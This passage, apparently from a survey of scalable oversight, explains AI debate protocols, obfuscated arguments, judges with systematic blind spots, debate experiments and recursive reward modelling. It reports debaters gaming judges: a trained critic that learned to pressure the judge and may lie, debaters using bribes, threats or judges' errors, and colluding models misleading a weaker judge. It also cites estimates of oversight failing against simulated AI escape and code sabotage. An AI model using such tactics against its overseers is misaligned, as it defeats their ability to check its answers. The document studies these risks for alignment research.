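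If Alice had told the truth throughout, the final entry would have matched no matter which halves Bob disputed. Irving and colleagues use the same halving to count prime numbers. Nobody could test every number below 2¹⁰⁰, but after 100 rounds the judge has to test only one.

A judge who checked one random entry would have had a 1/1,024 chance of finding the false one. Bob would have had the same chance if he had guessed, because the probability of picking the right half ten times in a row is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1/1,024. The procedure works because Bob knows which half contains the false entry at each step.

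Alice's own figures required donation 389 to be $150, and it wasn't, so the judge knows that her account of the total is wrong and why. But the judge has not seen the other 1,023 entries and does not know the true total. Alice's total could even be right, if two mistakes in her breakdown cancelled out, although a capable debater with the right total would have no reason to misstate its parts.

If Alice wins, the judge has much less to go on. They have seen one correct entry out of 1,024, which is almost no evidence by itself. Let *c* be the probability that Bob would have led the judge to an error if there had been one, and suppose the judge initially gave Alice a 1/2 chance of being right. If an honest Alice always wins, her victory raises that probability to 1/(2 − *c*), which is 99% when *c* is 0.99 but only 50.02% when Bob is guessing. The transcript can be identical in the two cases,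 so nearly all of the judge's confidence must come from what they believe about Bob.

Irving and colleagues describe the outcome similarly. They write that the reason for an answer may be the whole tree of possible points and counterpoints, which is too large to show anyone. One path through the tree is evidence about the rest, provided that strong opponents chose it.

### Mistakes that neither side can find

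Bob could tell which half was wrong because he had added up the donations himself. Suppose instead that he has only seen the charity's bank balance and the ledger is far too long to add up. He knows that Alice's total is wrong but not which half is wrong, so he has to guess, and Alice almost always wins. He could solve this by showing the judge the bank statement, but not if his confidence came from something he couldn't show, such as long experience of what charities of this size take in.

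Barnes and Christiano described this problem in *Debate update* (2020), after running debates between people on physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build what they call an obfuscated argument. Both sides know its conclusion is false, so at least one step must be false, but neither knows which.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that cryptographers published as a factoring challenge. A quick test shows that the number is not prime without revealing its factors. In a slightly tidied version of the example, Alice claims that it is prime and offers two steps: there is no factor between 1 and some number X, and none between X and the number's square root. (A number with no factor between 1 and its square root is prime.) Bob knows that one of the steps must be false. If he could reliably tell which, he could keep halving the range until he found a factor,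 which would solve the challenge. Since he can't, he can only insist that there is a mistake somewhere, and Alice can say the same about his proof that the quick test works.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular argument would defeat debate, because Bob might convince the judge that flaws in his proof would be much easier to find than factors. They worry more about the physics questions, for which they could always construct an obfuscated argument that they could not tell from an honest one. To do this, the liar picks a sub-claim that is probably true if their answer is right, and about as likely to be true as false if it is wrong. The liar argues for it, then repeats the process. If the answer is wrong and the sub-claims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is about one in a thousand. The argument is almost certainly broken, but even the liar doesn't know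 which sub-claim is false.

Honest arguments can look like dishonest ones because they are often long too, and one error can invalidate them. Barnes and Christiano wrote out one honest argument that had around 30 parts with less than half of it expanded. To rule for the honest side on a single part, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, a requirement Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

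They concluded that debate can establish an argument only if it is small enough to search for a flaw, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to make it wrong. If the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the reach of debate falls from PSPACE to MA, the class of claims that a judge can check from a single written proof with the help of some coin flips. In theory, this removes most of the power that the opponent had added.

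Barnes and Christiano attribute the problem to concepts that experts have and laypeople lack. An expert can often be 90% confident of an answer but unable to write, in any reasonable time, an argument for it that a layperson could check at every step. The expert's own argument may be short because it uses these concepts, which the expert may trust because of experience they can't put into words. The version for laypeople is a different and much longer argument, and the expert may be no better than anyone else at finding its mistakes.

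### Protocols for debaters with limited computing power

The PSPACE theorem assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which an honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps to succeed against a liar who uses exponentially many.

Their protocols also cover processes that involve chance. The halving game fails on these because Alice can choose the random outcomes in her favor, making each step look plausible even though the overall result is extremely improbable.

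Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, restate one of the protocols. Alice claims that a long procedure, written in ordinary language and consulting human judgement at some steps, answers yes with probability at least 2/3. She works through it one bit at a time, each time stating the probability that the next bit is a 1. Alice and the other debater, Bob, each contribute a random number, and the two numbers together decide the bit, so neither debater controls the randomness. Bob can stop the debate at any point and dispute the latest probability. If the disputed step is a human judgement, the judge puts that one question to people many times and checks whether Alice's figure was close enough. If Bob never objects, the last bit is the verdict.

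When the right answer is yes, Alice has a strategy that wins at least two thirds of the time, whatever Bob does. This guarantee requires the procedure to be *K*-Lipschitz. Roughly, if the probability of each human judgement shifts by a small amount, the probability of the final answer can shift by at most *K* times as much. A procedure that depends on a series of finely balanced judgements has a large *K*, and the number of human answers the judge must sample grows with the square of *K*. Even when *K* is 1, Holland and colleagues' formula requires at least 20 million answers to the disputed question. That number does not grow with the length of the procedure, and constants in proofs of this kind are often much larger than practice requires. Still, no group of people will answer one question 20 million times, so a model that predicts human answers would have to stand in for them.

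In these results, the human judgements also define what is correct, as Zhang and colleagues point out. The guaranteed "right answer" is therefore the one the procedure would reach using those judgements, even if they contain mistakes.

For obfuscated arguments, the most important assumption is that Alice can write out every step in a form that people can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this form can be far too long for the AI to produce, even when the AI's own version is short. Doubly-efficient debate therefore deals with liars who have more computing power than their opponents, but it does not help an expert whose reasons become too long to write out when they are spelled out for a layperson.

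Prover–estimator debate, which the same three researchers proposed in 2025, addresses that case more directly. Elasky and colleagues say it aims to reduce the risk of arguments that persuade the judge but are hard to evaluate. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each, but doesn't have to find the false one. Alice must then pick one sub-claim and say whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and they repeat the process on that sub-claim.

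For the RSA argument, Bob can say that each of the two steps has a 50% chance of being true but that they can't both be true. Alice doesn't know where the factors are either, so she can't show that either figure is too low, and her ignorance no longer helps her. An honest debater is guaranteed to be able to win with about as much computing power as the opponent has.

This guarantee depends on the argument being stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its sub-claims don't change the conclusion much. Long chains of reasoning tend to be unstable. Suppose that an honest Alice has a correct 1,000-step proof, and treat the chances of error in each step as independent. If Bob gives each step a probability of 99.9%, the whole proof has a probability of about 37%. At 99.99% per step, it has a probability of about 90%. To win, Alice has to show the judge that 99.9% was too low for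 some step, and human judgement is rarely that precise. So a liar gains little from an obfuscated argument under this protocol, but an honest debater whose only argument is long and unstable may not be able to prove a true claim. Such arguments are common in mathematics. Much everyday reasoning is more stable because it rests on several independent considerations and still holds if one of them fails.

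A simpler way to handle obfuscation is to let debates end without a decision. The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes a scheme in which the judge can leave a question open if neither side makes a complete and convincing case. The judge then doesn't have to guess whether there is a mistake that no one has located. The update accepts that some questions will take extremely large amounts of resources to resolve and that others may be impossible to resolve.

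### How little the judge has to read

Human judges have limited time, so it matters how much of a debate they must read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines a problem's debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must read, from the question and the transcript together, to decide correctly.

The main technique is cross-examination. It treats a computation as a network of simple gates, each of which combines two bits into one. Alice writes down the value of every gate. Bob either accepts all the values or names one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads which gate Bob named, then looks up Alice's values for that gate and its two inputs. With *s* gates, the judge reads log₂ *s* + 3 bits, which is 23 bits for about a million gates.

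The paper also proves that a judge can decide every problem that an efficient debate can settle by reading a number of bits proportional to log *n*, where *n* is the length of the question. This number can't be reduced much. The verdict of a judge who reads *k* bits can depend on at most 2*ᵏ* different bits, so a question whose answer depends on all of 1,024 bits requires reading at least ten.

These results assume all-powerful debaters and limit only what the judge reads. Alice still has to write out the whole computation, and Bob still has to find the error, so obfuscated arguments remain as much of a problem as before.

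Very little of the argument reaches the judge. Of the 23 bits, 20 only locate one gate out of a million, and the other three describe the computation at that gate. Researchers improve debate by shrinking the share of the argument that the judge sees, so a protocol that is better by this measure leaves the judge knowing less about why the answer is right.

### Judges with blind spots

When the verdict depends on one step, the judge has to get that step right, and being accurate on average isn't enough if a debater knows where the judge makes mistakes. Suppose the judge of the ledger reads a certain handwritten 7 as a 1, and this affects 10 of the 1,024 entries. The judge would misread a randomly chosen entry only about 1% of the time. But a dishonest Bob who knows about the sevens can dispute whichever half contains one of them, ten times in a row, until only that entry is left, and beat an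 honest Alice every time. A dishonest Alice can hide her false figure in one of the same entries.

Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) analysed this weakness. They showed that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win, and suggested diverse juries as a possible remedy, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). For a jury to help, its judges must make different errors. If three judges each err 10% of the time, independently, the majority errs 2.8% of the time. But if all three misread the same sevens, so does the majority, and adding more judges of the same kind doesn't help. Voudouris and colleagues also argue that researchers should test judges on the worst claims a debater could steer them towards, since an average over typical claims hides the problem.

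Another approach is to seek arguments that hold even when some human answers are wrong. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. Bob may overrule the human answers on any set of questions making up at most ε of the total. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that still holds whichever such set Bob overrules.

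If ε is 1% in the ledger case, Bob can overrule ten entries. Alice can no longer establish an exact total, since changing one entry changes the sum. If 950 donations were over $20, she can still establish that at least 900 were.

The 1% error rate depends on which questions are counted. People may be wrong about 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters won't ask normal questions. They may concentrate on unusual questions that people nearly always get wrong, and those questions could all fall within the 1%.

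A debater could also bypass the judge's reasoning. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) raises the possibility of bribes and threats, which the debater need not be able to carry out as long as the judge believes them. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) predicts that, with current models and protocols, debate training will by default teach systems to exploit the judge unless developers restrict what the debaters can do.

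### What the judge receives

Debate addresses the third premise of the verification argument, that the judge cannot verify the steps. It isolates the one step that matters to the dispute and makes it small enough to check. It doesn't change the judge's capacity or the number of steps left unchecked. The judge accepts those steps because Bob had a strong incentive to object to them and didn't.

That makes debate mainly a source of assurance. Goldman's novice has to infer from the experts' performance which of them knows more. The debate judge's main advantage is being able to check one part of the dispute directly. A judge who sees that a step is false has a real reason to reject it, but has much weaker grounds for accepting a claim because its debater survived a challenge, since those grounds depend on how good the challenger was.

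In some debates, the judge does learn the reasons. In the holiday example, the choice depended on a passport and a two-week service, and by the end the judge knew about both and why they mattered. The same will happen whenever the deciding considerations are few enough to fit in one line of argument and the judge can follow each of them. This is most likely when the judge lacked only information.

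A judge can sometimes check a step without understanding the concepts in it. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long that comes down to whether four statements fit together: the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, forgetful functors are unique, left adjoints are unique, and therefore the free functor is unique. If the debaters agree on the first three, someone who has never heard of a functor can still see that the fourth follows and name the winner. Irving and colleagues expected this example to make readers uneasy and doubted it would carry over to reasoning that can't be reduced to such mechanical steps.

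Some researchers want more from debate than a correct verdict. The speaker in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk about the research programme behind Anthropic's 2023 experiments, hopes that any answer people rely on will go back to "a context in which the human fully understood why that answer is correct". In that programme, the judge evaluates the entire argument instead of one disputed step, and the aim is for the judge to learn anything that the debater "could fully justify" to them. Such a judge comes much closer to having the reasons. But the judge has to follow the whole argument, which is impossible under the third premise, so debate is most likely to end undecided on the very questions people wanted it to settle.

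## What experiments with weaker judges in debates have found

Most debate experiments use a looser format than the theory, in which the debaters narrow their dispute to one step. In the experiments, the judge reads the whole exchange, usually a few short speeches from each side, and picks an answer. How much the debate helps the judge depends heavily on what the judge lacked beforehand.

### Hidden texts

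In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two copies of a language model read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judges had to choose between the two answers without seeing the story, but the debaters could quote from it, and a program marked every quotation that matched the original. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% of the time without help. Language models acting as judges were right 76% of the time after a debate and 48% without help. When judges instead heard from a single consultant, who had to defend the wrong answer half the time, humans were right 78% of the time and language models 54%.

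Most of the benefit of debate seems to have come from the quotations. In experiments by Khan and colleagues, a GPT-4-Turbo judge did better when the debaters could only quote than when they could both quote and argue, and it did worse when they could only argue. The debaters' explanations of the quotations therefore hurt the judge's performance on balance, because they made the debater with the wrong answer more persuasive.

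Debaters can give a judge a hidden fact more easily than a piece of reasoning. If one debater's verified quotation is misleading, the opponent can quote the next sentence. But when the judge lacks a skill, the debaters have no passage to quote and must get the judge to understand how the parts of the problem fit together. The judge needs that same skill to check what they say.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested judges both with and without an information disadvantage, using Gemini 1.5 Pro for both debaters. When the judge couldn't see an article that the debaters could, every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, did better with a debate than alone, but showing the judge the article worked better still. On mathematics, coding, logic and science questions where nothing was hidden, GPT-3.5 gained a little from debate, Gemini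 1.0 Pro showed no statistically significant gain, and Gemma did better without it.

Kenton and colleagues also looked at consultants who defended the answer they themselves favored. The judges found them about equally convincing whether they were right or wrong, so *a* was close to *f*. Adding an opponent lowered *f* a lot but *a* only slightly.

### When the judge can see everything

Elasky and colleagues studied the skill gap again in May 2026 with newer models. In their version of debate, a proposer writes a solution and argues for it. A critic, the same model with different instructions, agrees or disagrees and gives reasons. Each side then gets a rebuttal. The judge sees the task, the solution and all the speeches, and decides whether the solution is correct. Consultancy is the same procedure without the critic. The tasks were 976 programming problems and the 120 evaluation puzzles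 of ARC-AGI-2.

The judges were scored by macro-F1 because a judge who nearly always gives the same verdict can still have high accuracy. For the verdict "correct", precision *P* is the share of solutions the judge calls correct that really are correct, and recall *R* is the share of correct solutions that the judge calls correct. F1 is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which is low if either number is low. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect". If 75% of solutions are correct, a judge who approves everything is 75% accurate. Its F1 is 0.86 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is only 0.43.

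| System and judge | Task | Solved alone, system and judge | Change in macro-F1, debate over consultancy | Judge did its own checking, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7%, 65.2% | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5%, 12.5% | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5%, 28.8% | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
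| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7%, 59.0% | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

Debate helped in three pairings and made no difference in two. The gain in the top row shrank to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge a simpler prompt, because consultancy worked better with that prompt. In the three successful pairings, *f* fell by 7 to 10 points, while judges rejected correct solutions about as often as before.

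Almost all of this gain came from the critic's first statement. In 94% to 99% of cases in the successful pairings, judges who saw no rebuttals reached the same verdict as judges who saw them. On the programming problems, adding a second consultant did not close the gap, so the benefit there didn't come just from using more computing power. For labelling answers, Elasky and colleagues suggest a less compute-intensive procedure in which one system answers, another reviews the answer once, and the judge decides. This procedure drops most of the back-and-forth that in theory makes debate effective.

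### Checking a claim or summarizing testimony

Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for debate to help. One is that the critic must be better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when shown only the solution. In the gpt-oss pairing the critic was slightly worse than the judge, and in the smaller Qwen pairing it was only 0.7 points better, so those judges had almost nothing to gain. All the debaters were better at checking solutions than at producing them, including the two in the pairings where debate failed, so that ability alone isn't enough.

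The judge must also treat the critic's statement as a claim to check. Suppose the critic says that a program gives the wrong output when the input is zero. A judge who works through the program with that input sees the error and has a reason to reject the program. Another judge might note only that the critic is concerned about unusual inputs while the proposer stands by the solution, and decide between them on general impressions. That judge has two pieces of conflicting testimony, like Goldman's novice, and may not learn anything from the critic even if the critic is right.

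To measure this, the researchers reviewed the judges' written responses and recorded how often judges who gave correct verdicts had worked something out for themselves (last column of the table). In the successful pairings, the judges were already checking under consultancy, and the critic directed them to better things to check. In the other two pairings, judges did less of their own checking when there was a critic. For gpt-oss-20B, the rate fell from 82% to 31%.

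The Gemini result matters most for the verification argument. Gemini 3 Flash solved only one puzzle in eight by itself, yet it gained as much from the critic as a judge that could solve 65% of its problems. Evidently, a judge can be far too weak to find a solution and still confirm that a proposed rule doesn't fit one of the grids. Premise 3, that the judge cannot verify the steps, is therefore often false for the step a good critic picks out. As in the theory, though, the judge mostly learns why a wrong answer is wrong this way.

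Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Both conditions held in three pairings and both failed in two, so the results can't show whether either would be enough alone. In the successful pairings, the judges' macro-F1 came within 3 points of the critic's, as it would if they had simply copied its verdict. The evidence against copying is the judges' written reasoning, which may not accurately describe how they decided. Developers also need an answer key to find out whether a critic is better than a judge, which is a limitation of sandwiching too.

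### Human judges with opinions of their own

People often come to a debate with a mistaken belief that the debate has to change. Carro and colleagues tested this in October 2026. They wrote questions about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, and had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides in three short turns. Participants from an online panel picked one of two answers before and after reading the debate. The researchers arranged for about half of the participants to start with a false general belief about the topic.

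Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who answered a question and then read a debate about it (p = 0.028). Among people who questioned a single consultant instead, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The study collected 507 human judgements across five conditions, with about 90 people in the debate condition and 80 in consultancy, judging from the percentages. The debate group also started below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of its rise may be regression to the mean. The two groups' final scores differ by about nine points, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large between groups of this size about a quarter of the time. The result favors debate, but much less decisively than the 28-point gain that Khan and colleagues' human judges made with verified quotations.

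Language models had mixed results when they judged the same debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not statistically significant. The small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that the stronger models already knew most of the facts and had little to gain. They think debate may help most when it gives the judge information it lacks, which also fits the earlier results on hidden texts.

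The study also tested the juries that Voudouris and colleagues had recommended. Majority votes among human judges were 43.1% accurate before the debate and 62.5% accurate after it. Letting people discuss the debate in groups did not improve accuracy further. Among language models, discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3%, but it did not help panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4. Judges in the panels of copies tended to go along with the majority, and those with the right answer were more likely to abandon it than those with the wrong answer were to correct it. This is consistent with the argument for diverse juries.

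### The transfer test

According to Hills, someone who understands why a claim is true can draw the right conclusion in a similar case. To test whether judges learn reasons in this sense, Carro and colleagues had some participants read a debate on one question and then answer a different question on the same topic.

In one example, a participant believes supersonic airliners never existed. The debate is about whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flights or only supported exploratory research. Afterwards, the participant must say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. A participant who realised from the debate that such airliners carried passengers should now get this right.

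Accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% on the new question afterwards. Carro and colleagues conclude that the benefit appears to transfer, because 58.4% is almost the same as the 57.6% for people who answered the question under debate. But the difference between those two groups could plausibly be anything from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so the match is weak evidence. Testing directly whether 58.4% is better than guessing gave p = 1.0 after correction for the study's many tests. This doesn't mean that transfer is absent, because the 95% confidence interval for accuracy on the new question runs from 49% to 67%, which is compatible with anything from no transfer to a good deal of it.

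Even a clear positive result would have been hard to interpret, because the researchers required each debater to argue in line with a general position, such as that supersonic airliners had existed. A participant could take the debater's word for that position and work out the second answer from it. The participant's beliefs would then have changed beyond the original question, which has some value, but the participant might still not know what supports the new belief. A better test of understanding would use a second question that someone could answer only by reusing the winning argument.

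### Training against a critic

In the experiments described so far, the debaters did not learn from the verdicts. Irving and colleagues had proposed debate as a way to train systems, and a Google DeepMind team that again included Kenton tried this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026). Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing the task better, here by winning the judge's approval for wrong answers.

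The team trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge, whose votes set the rewards, was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model that could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. In the debate version, the model in training played both roles. As Alice it wrote a solution, and as Bob it criticised one, within a limit of 50 to 150 words. The judge voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes that it was correct, and Bob's was the remaining share. The team used the true answers only to measure progress.

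The model's peak accuracy was 72.6% when it trained on the judge's verdicts without a critic, 74.7% when it trained with debate, and 77.3% when it trained on the true answers. Debate therefore gained 2.1 points, or about 45% of the 4.7-point gap between training without a critic and training on the true answers. Later in training, accuracy without a critic fell while the reward kept rising, but accuracy with debate stayed near its peak. This stability is more useful than the small gain in peak accuracy, because developers who have no answer key cannot tell when the peak has passed and they should stop training.

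Bob's behavior was less encouraging. Many of his critiques pointed to real gaps, but he also learned to pressure the judge, and in early trials without a word limit he won almost every debate. The limit fixed this, but it leaves Bob little room to explain a subtle error. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in their account of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* for general readers, compare the ideal Bob to a defense attorney who argues as hard as possible whatever the truth. Bob may even lie, as long as Alice's solutions come out right. Nobody needs to learn anything from Bob, because the developers keep only Alice's first answer once training is over.

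Another experiment bears more closely on whether a stronger system can pass on its reasons. The team kept Alice fixed and used the true answers to reward Bob. In one version, Bob was rewarded for correctly saying whether Alice's solution was right, and he learned to do this well. In the other, he was rewarded when the judge reached the right verdict, and he improved only slowly. So the model could learn which solutions were right but had trouble learning to convince a weaker model.

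The researchers suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge stuck too closely to its first assessment. Bob may also have recognised wrong solutions without being able to say what was wrong with them, like the experts behind the problem of obfuscated arguments. The team has not yet investigated these explanations. The judge did not change during training, so premise 4 of the verification argument, that the judge's capacity is fixed, was true by design. The result therefore doesn't show how Bob would have done with a judge who could learn from one critique to the next.

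### Experts who settle the matter themselves

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models cooperate instead of compete. Two strong models that disagreed about a question looked for the point causing their disagreement and discussed it for up to five turns. Either could adopt the other's answer. A much weaker model, either GPT-4o-mini or Gemma 3 4B, then read the exchange and decided. The researchers used 620 very hard multiple-choice questions that one of the strong models had initially answered correctly and the other incorrectly.

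| What the judge had to go on | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing but the question | 19.6% |
| A debate between the two models | 49.2% |
| Separate arguments from each model | 57.0% |
| A collaborative discussion | 62.1% |
| For comparison: the better model's own initial answers | 64.6% |

Exactly one of the two models was right, so a judge who picked between them at random would have scored 50%. The debates therefore did not help judges decide which model to believe. Collaboration worked much better, but judges would have done slightly better by always siding with the more accurate model.

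The judges also contributed very little. The two models nearly always ended in agreement, and the judge adopted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases, in effect deferring to the models whatever reasoning they gave. This helps to explain why the weakest judges benefited most. In a comparison using one pair of models, collaboration beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judges but lost to it by about 3 points for stronger ones, who could make some use of the arguments and had more to lose by deferring.

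A judge who defers to experts is only as accurate as they are. When GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 discussed questions from Humanity's Last Exam, they often agreed on the wrong answer, and the judges scored about 38%, compared with about 57% when the same two models gave separate arguments. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the experts are honest. Two systems that share a mistake, or an interest in misleading the judge, can agree on a wrong answer.

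### As the gap grows

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how fast oversight deteriorates as the overseen system becomes more capable than its overseer. They had many language models play four games, with each model playing both the overseer and the system trying to get past the overseer. They gave every model an Elo rating in each role. Elo ratings come from chess, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. They compared these ratings with the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers, which they used as a measure of general ability.

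In the debate game, where the overseer was the judge, judges' ratings rose with their general ability, while debaters' ratings stayed flat. This is encouraging for debate, since it suggests that a more capable judge improves oversight and that more capable debaters aren't harder to judge. Khan and colleagues had found a stronger effect when judges couldn't read the story being debated. More persuasive debaters made those judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. In Kenton and colleagues' 2024 experiments, stronger debaters helped judges less than in Khan's study, and the benefit was clearest when the judge couldn't read the article. A more capable debater can find a better quotation, which any judge can read, but it is less clear that a more capable reasoner produces an argument that the same judge can follow.

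Engels and colleagues estimate how often oversight succeeds when a system is 400 points ahead of its overseer in general ability. Their estimates are 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia (a party game in which players look for a hidden traitor), 10.0% for spotting sabotage in computer code, and 9.4% for a simulated escape by an AI system. The debate figure is barely better than chance, since a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. Random play almost never succeeds in the other three games, so debate's higher success rate does not by itself show that it is safer.

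These figures are rough because they are extrapolated from straight lines fitted to role-played games. They already account for help from intermediate models. Engels and colleagues assume that a trusted model can oversee a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next, and they choose the number of stages that gives the best odds. Smaller gaps make each stage easier, but every stage has to succeed. If each of five stages works 95% of the time, independently of the others, the chain works only 77% of the time.

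## Recursive reward modelling: judges helped by trained assistants

A chain of overseers like the one Engels and colleagues modelled needs some way of producing each new overseer. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed one that keeps a person involved at every stage. It builds on ordinary reward modelling, the method behind RLHF, and repeats it on harder and harder tasks:

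1. The judge evaluates outputs on a task they can evaluate unaided. Developers train a reward model on those evaluations, then train a first assistant to score well on it.
2. The judge moves to a task that is too hard to evaluate alone. The assistant helps by finding information, summarising, or solving a sub-problem, and the judge gives the evaluation.
3. Developers train a second reward model on these assisted evaluations and use it to train a more capable system.
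4. That system helps the judge evaluate a harder task still, and so on.

One example is a system that writes fantasy novels. To evaluate a novel, the judge would have to read all of it. Assistants could instead summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Most educated people could do any of these jobs, so a judge can train assistants to do them.

Leike and colleagues compare the scheme to a company in which managers evaluate only the people who report to them. If everyone is competent, the company can do work that nobody in it could do or even quickly evaluate alone.

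### When evaluating is easier

The scheme assumes that evaluating an outcome is usually easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues concede that this fails for yes-or-no questions, where checking an answer takes as much work as finding it. They think the assumption holds again if the judge also asks for an explanation, because explanations are typically easier to evaluate than to produce. For such questions, then, the proposal depends on the system giving reasons that the judge can assess, but according to the verification argument, a weaker judge can't assess them.

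Recursive reward modelling also requires that a hard evaluation can be split into easier ones. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) gives a case where this may fail. To evaluate a plan for dealing with climate change, the judge may need answers to complex economic questions. Those answers may depend on predictions about the effects of climate change, so the sub-questions are no easier than the original.

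### A report and three assistants

Suppose a system writes a 90-page report recommending that a city replace its diesel buses with electric ones, and the judge is an official with one free afternoon to read it.

The first assistant takes a claim from the report and finds the passage that is supposed to support it. The official can compare the claim with the passage, so this assistant is fairly easy to train. A second assistant redoes the arithmetic, and the official can check its results with a calculator.

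The third assistant checks the argument, and it is much harder to train. It might object that the report bases its estimate of fuel savings on a city with mild winters, while batteries lose range in the cold. The official may not know whether this matters. But the first assistant can find figures for cold cities and the second can work out how they change the savings, so the official can tell whether the objection is sound. After enough evaluations like this, all three assistants can help train the system that writes the reports. That system might later help the official evaluate a transport plan for the whole region.

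Current models do the third job badly. *Tampered ML* (2026) asked frontier models to compare pairs of research proposals that differed by a single planted flaw. The models missed many of the flaws, and the order of the proposals affected their verdicts. They also rewarded detail and conventional practice even where these carried the flaw. The official's assistant has a harder task, because a real report doesn't come with a sound version for comparison.

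The official also has to assess the assistant's objections one by one. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. The paper explains that two AI reviewers can look equally competent by overall score even though one inflates minor concerns and the other misses a flaw in the method that any specialist would catch.

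Suppose the report leaves out the cost of installing chargers at the depots. Its sources are genuine, its sums are right, and its conclusion follows from what it includes. None of the three assistants checks for omissions, so the report passes. Leike and colleagues warn that a system may do anything with an aspect of its work that nobody evaluates. They suggest having one assistant propose a list of things to check and another look for gaps in the list. That would help, but someone would still have to recognise which gaps matter.

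### How errors add up

If the official relies on ten sub-evaluations that must all be right, and each is right 95% of the time independently of the others, all ten will be right about 60% of the time (0.95^10). For all ten to be right 95% of the time, each would have to be right about 99.5% of the time. If each of the ten depended on ten further evaluations that were right 95% of the time, all hundred would be right less than 1% of the time.

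The damage this does depends on how the judge combines the results. Suppose the official rejects a report if any of the ten checks finds a fault. A sound report then passes about 60% of the time. A report with one fault passes only if the relevant check misses it and the other nine raise no false alarm, which happens about 3% of the time. Most of the mistakes are therefore rejections of good reports, which do less harm in training than approvals of bad ones. The official has no such protection when one result depends on another. If the source assistant misreads a fuel price and the arithmetic assistant uses it, the official could approve a bad report or reject a good one.

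Leike and colleagues left it open whether mistakes grow from one round of training to the next or whether developers could dampen them, for instance by using several assistants for the same job. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, show how much such redundancy can achieve. They ask a model the same small question repeatedly until one answer is *k* votes ahead. If each vote is right with probability *p* and there is only one wrong alternative, the winning answer is right with probability

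1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*).

When *p* is 95%, requiring a lead of two votes makes each answer right 99.7% of the time, and all ten are right 97% of the time. This takes an average of 2.2 votes per question. With a lead of three, all ten are right 99.9% of the time.

The team used a lead of three on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time. With 20 disks the shortest solution takes over a million moves, and a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, got every one right. But the researchers had told it the strategy and split the task into single moves in advance, which nobody can do for a report on buses.

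Voting helps only if each vote is more likely to be right than wrong, and shared mistakes limit how much it helps, as they do with a jury in a debate. Suppose two of the five percentage points of error come from questions that every copy of the assistant gets wrong. Each sub-evaluation is then right at most 98% of the time, however many copies vote, and all ten are right at most 82% of the time.

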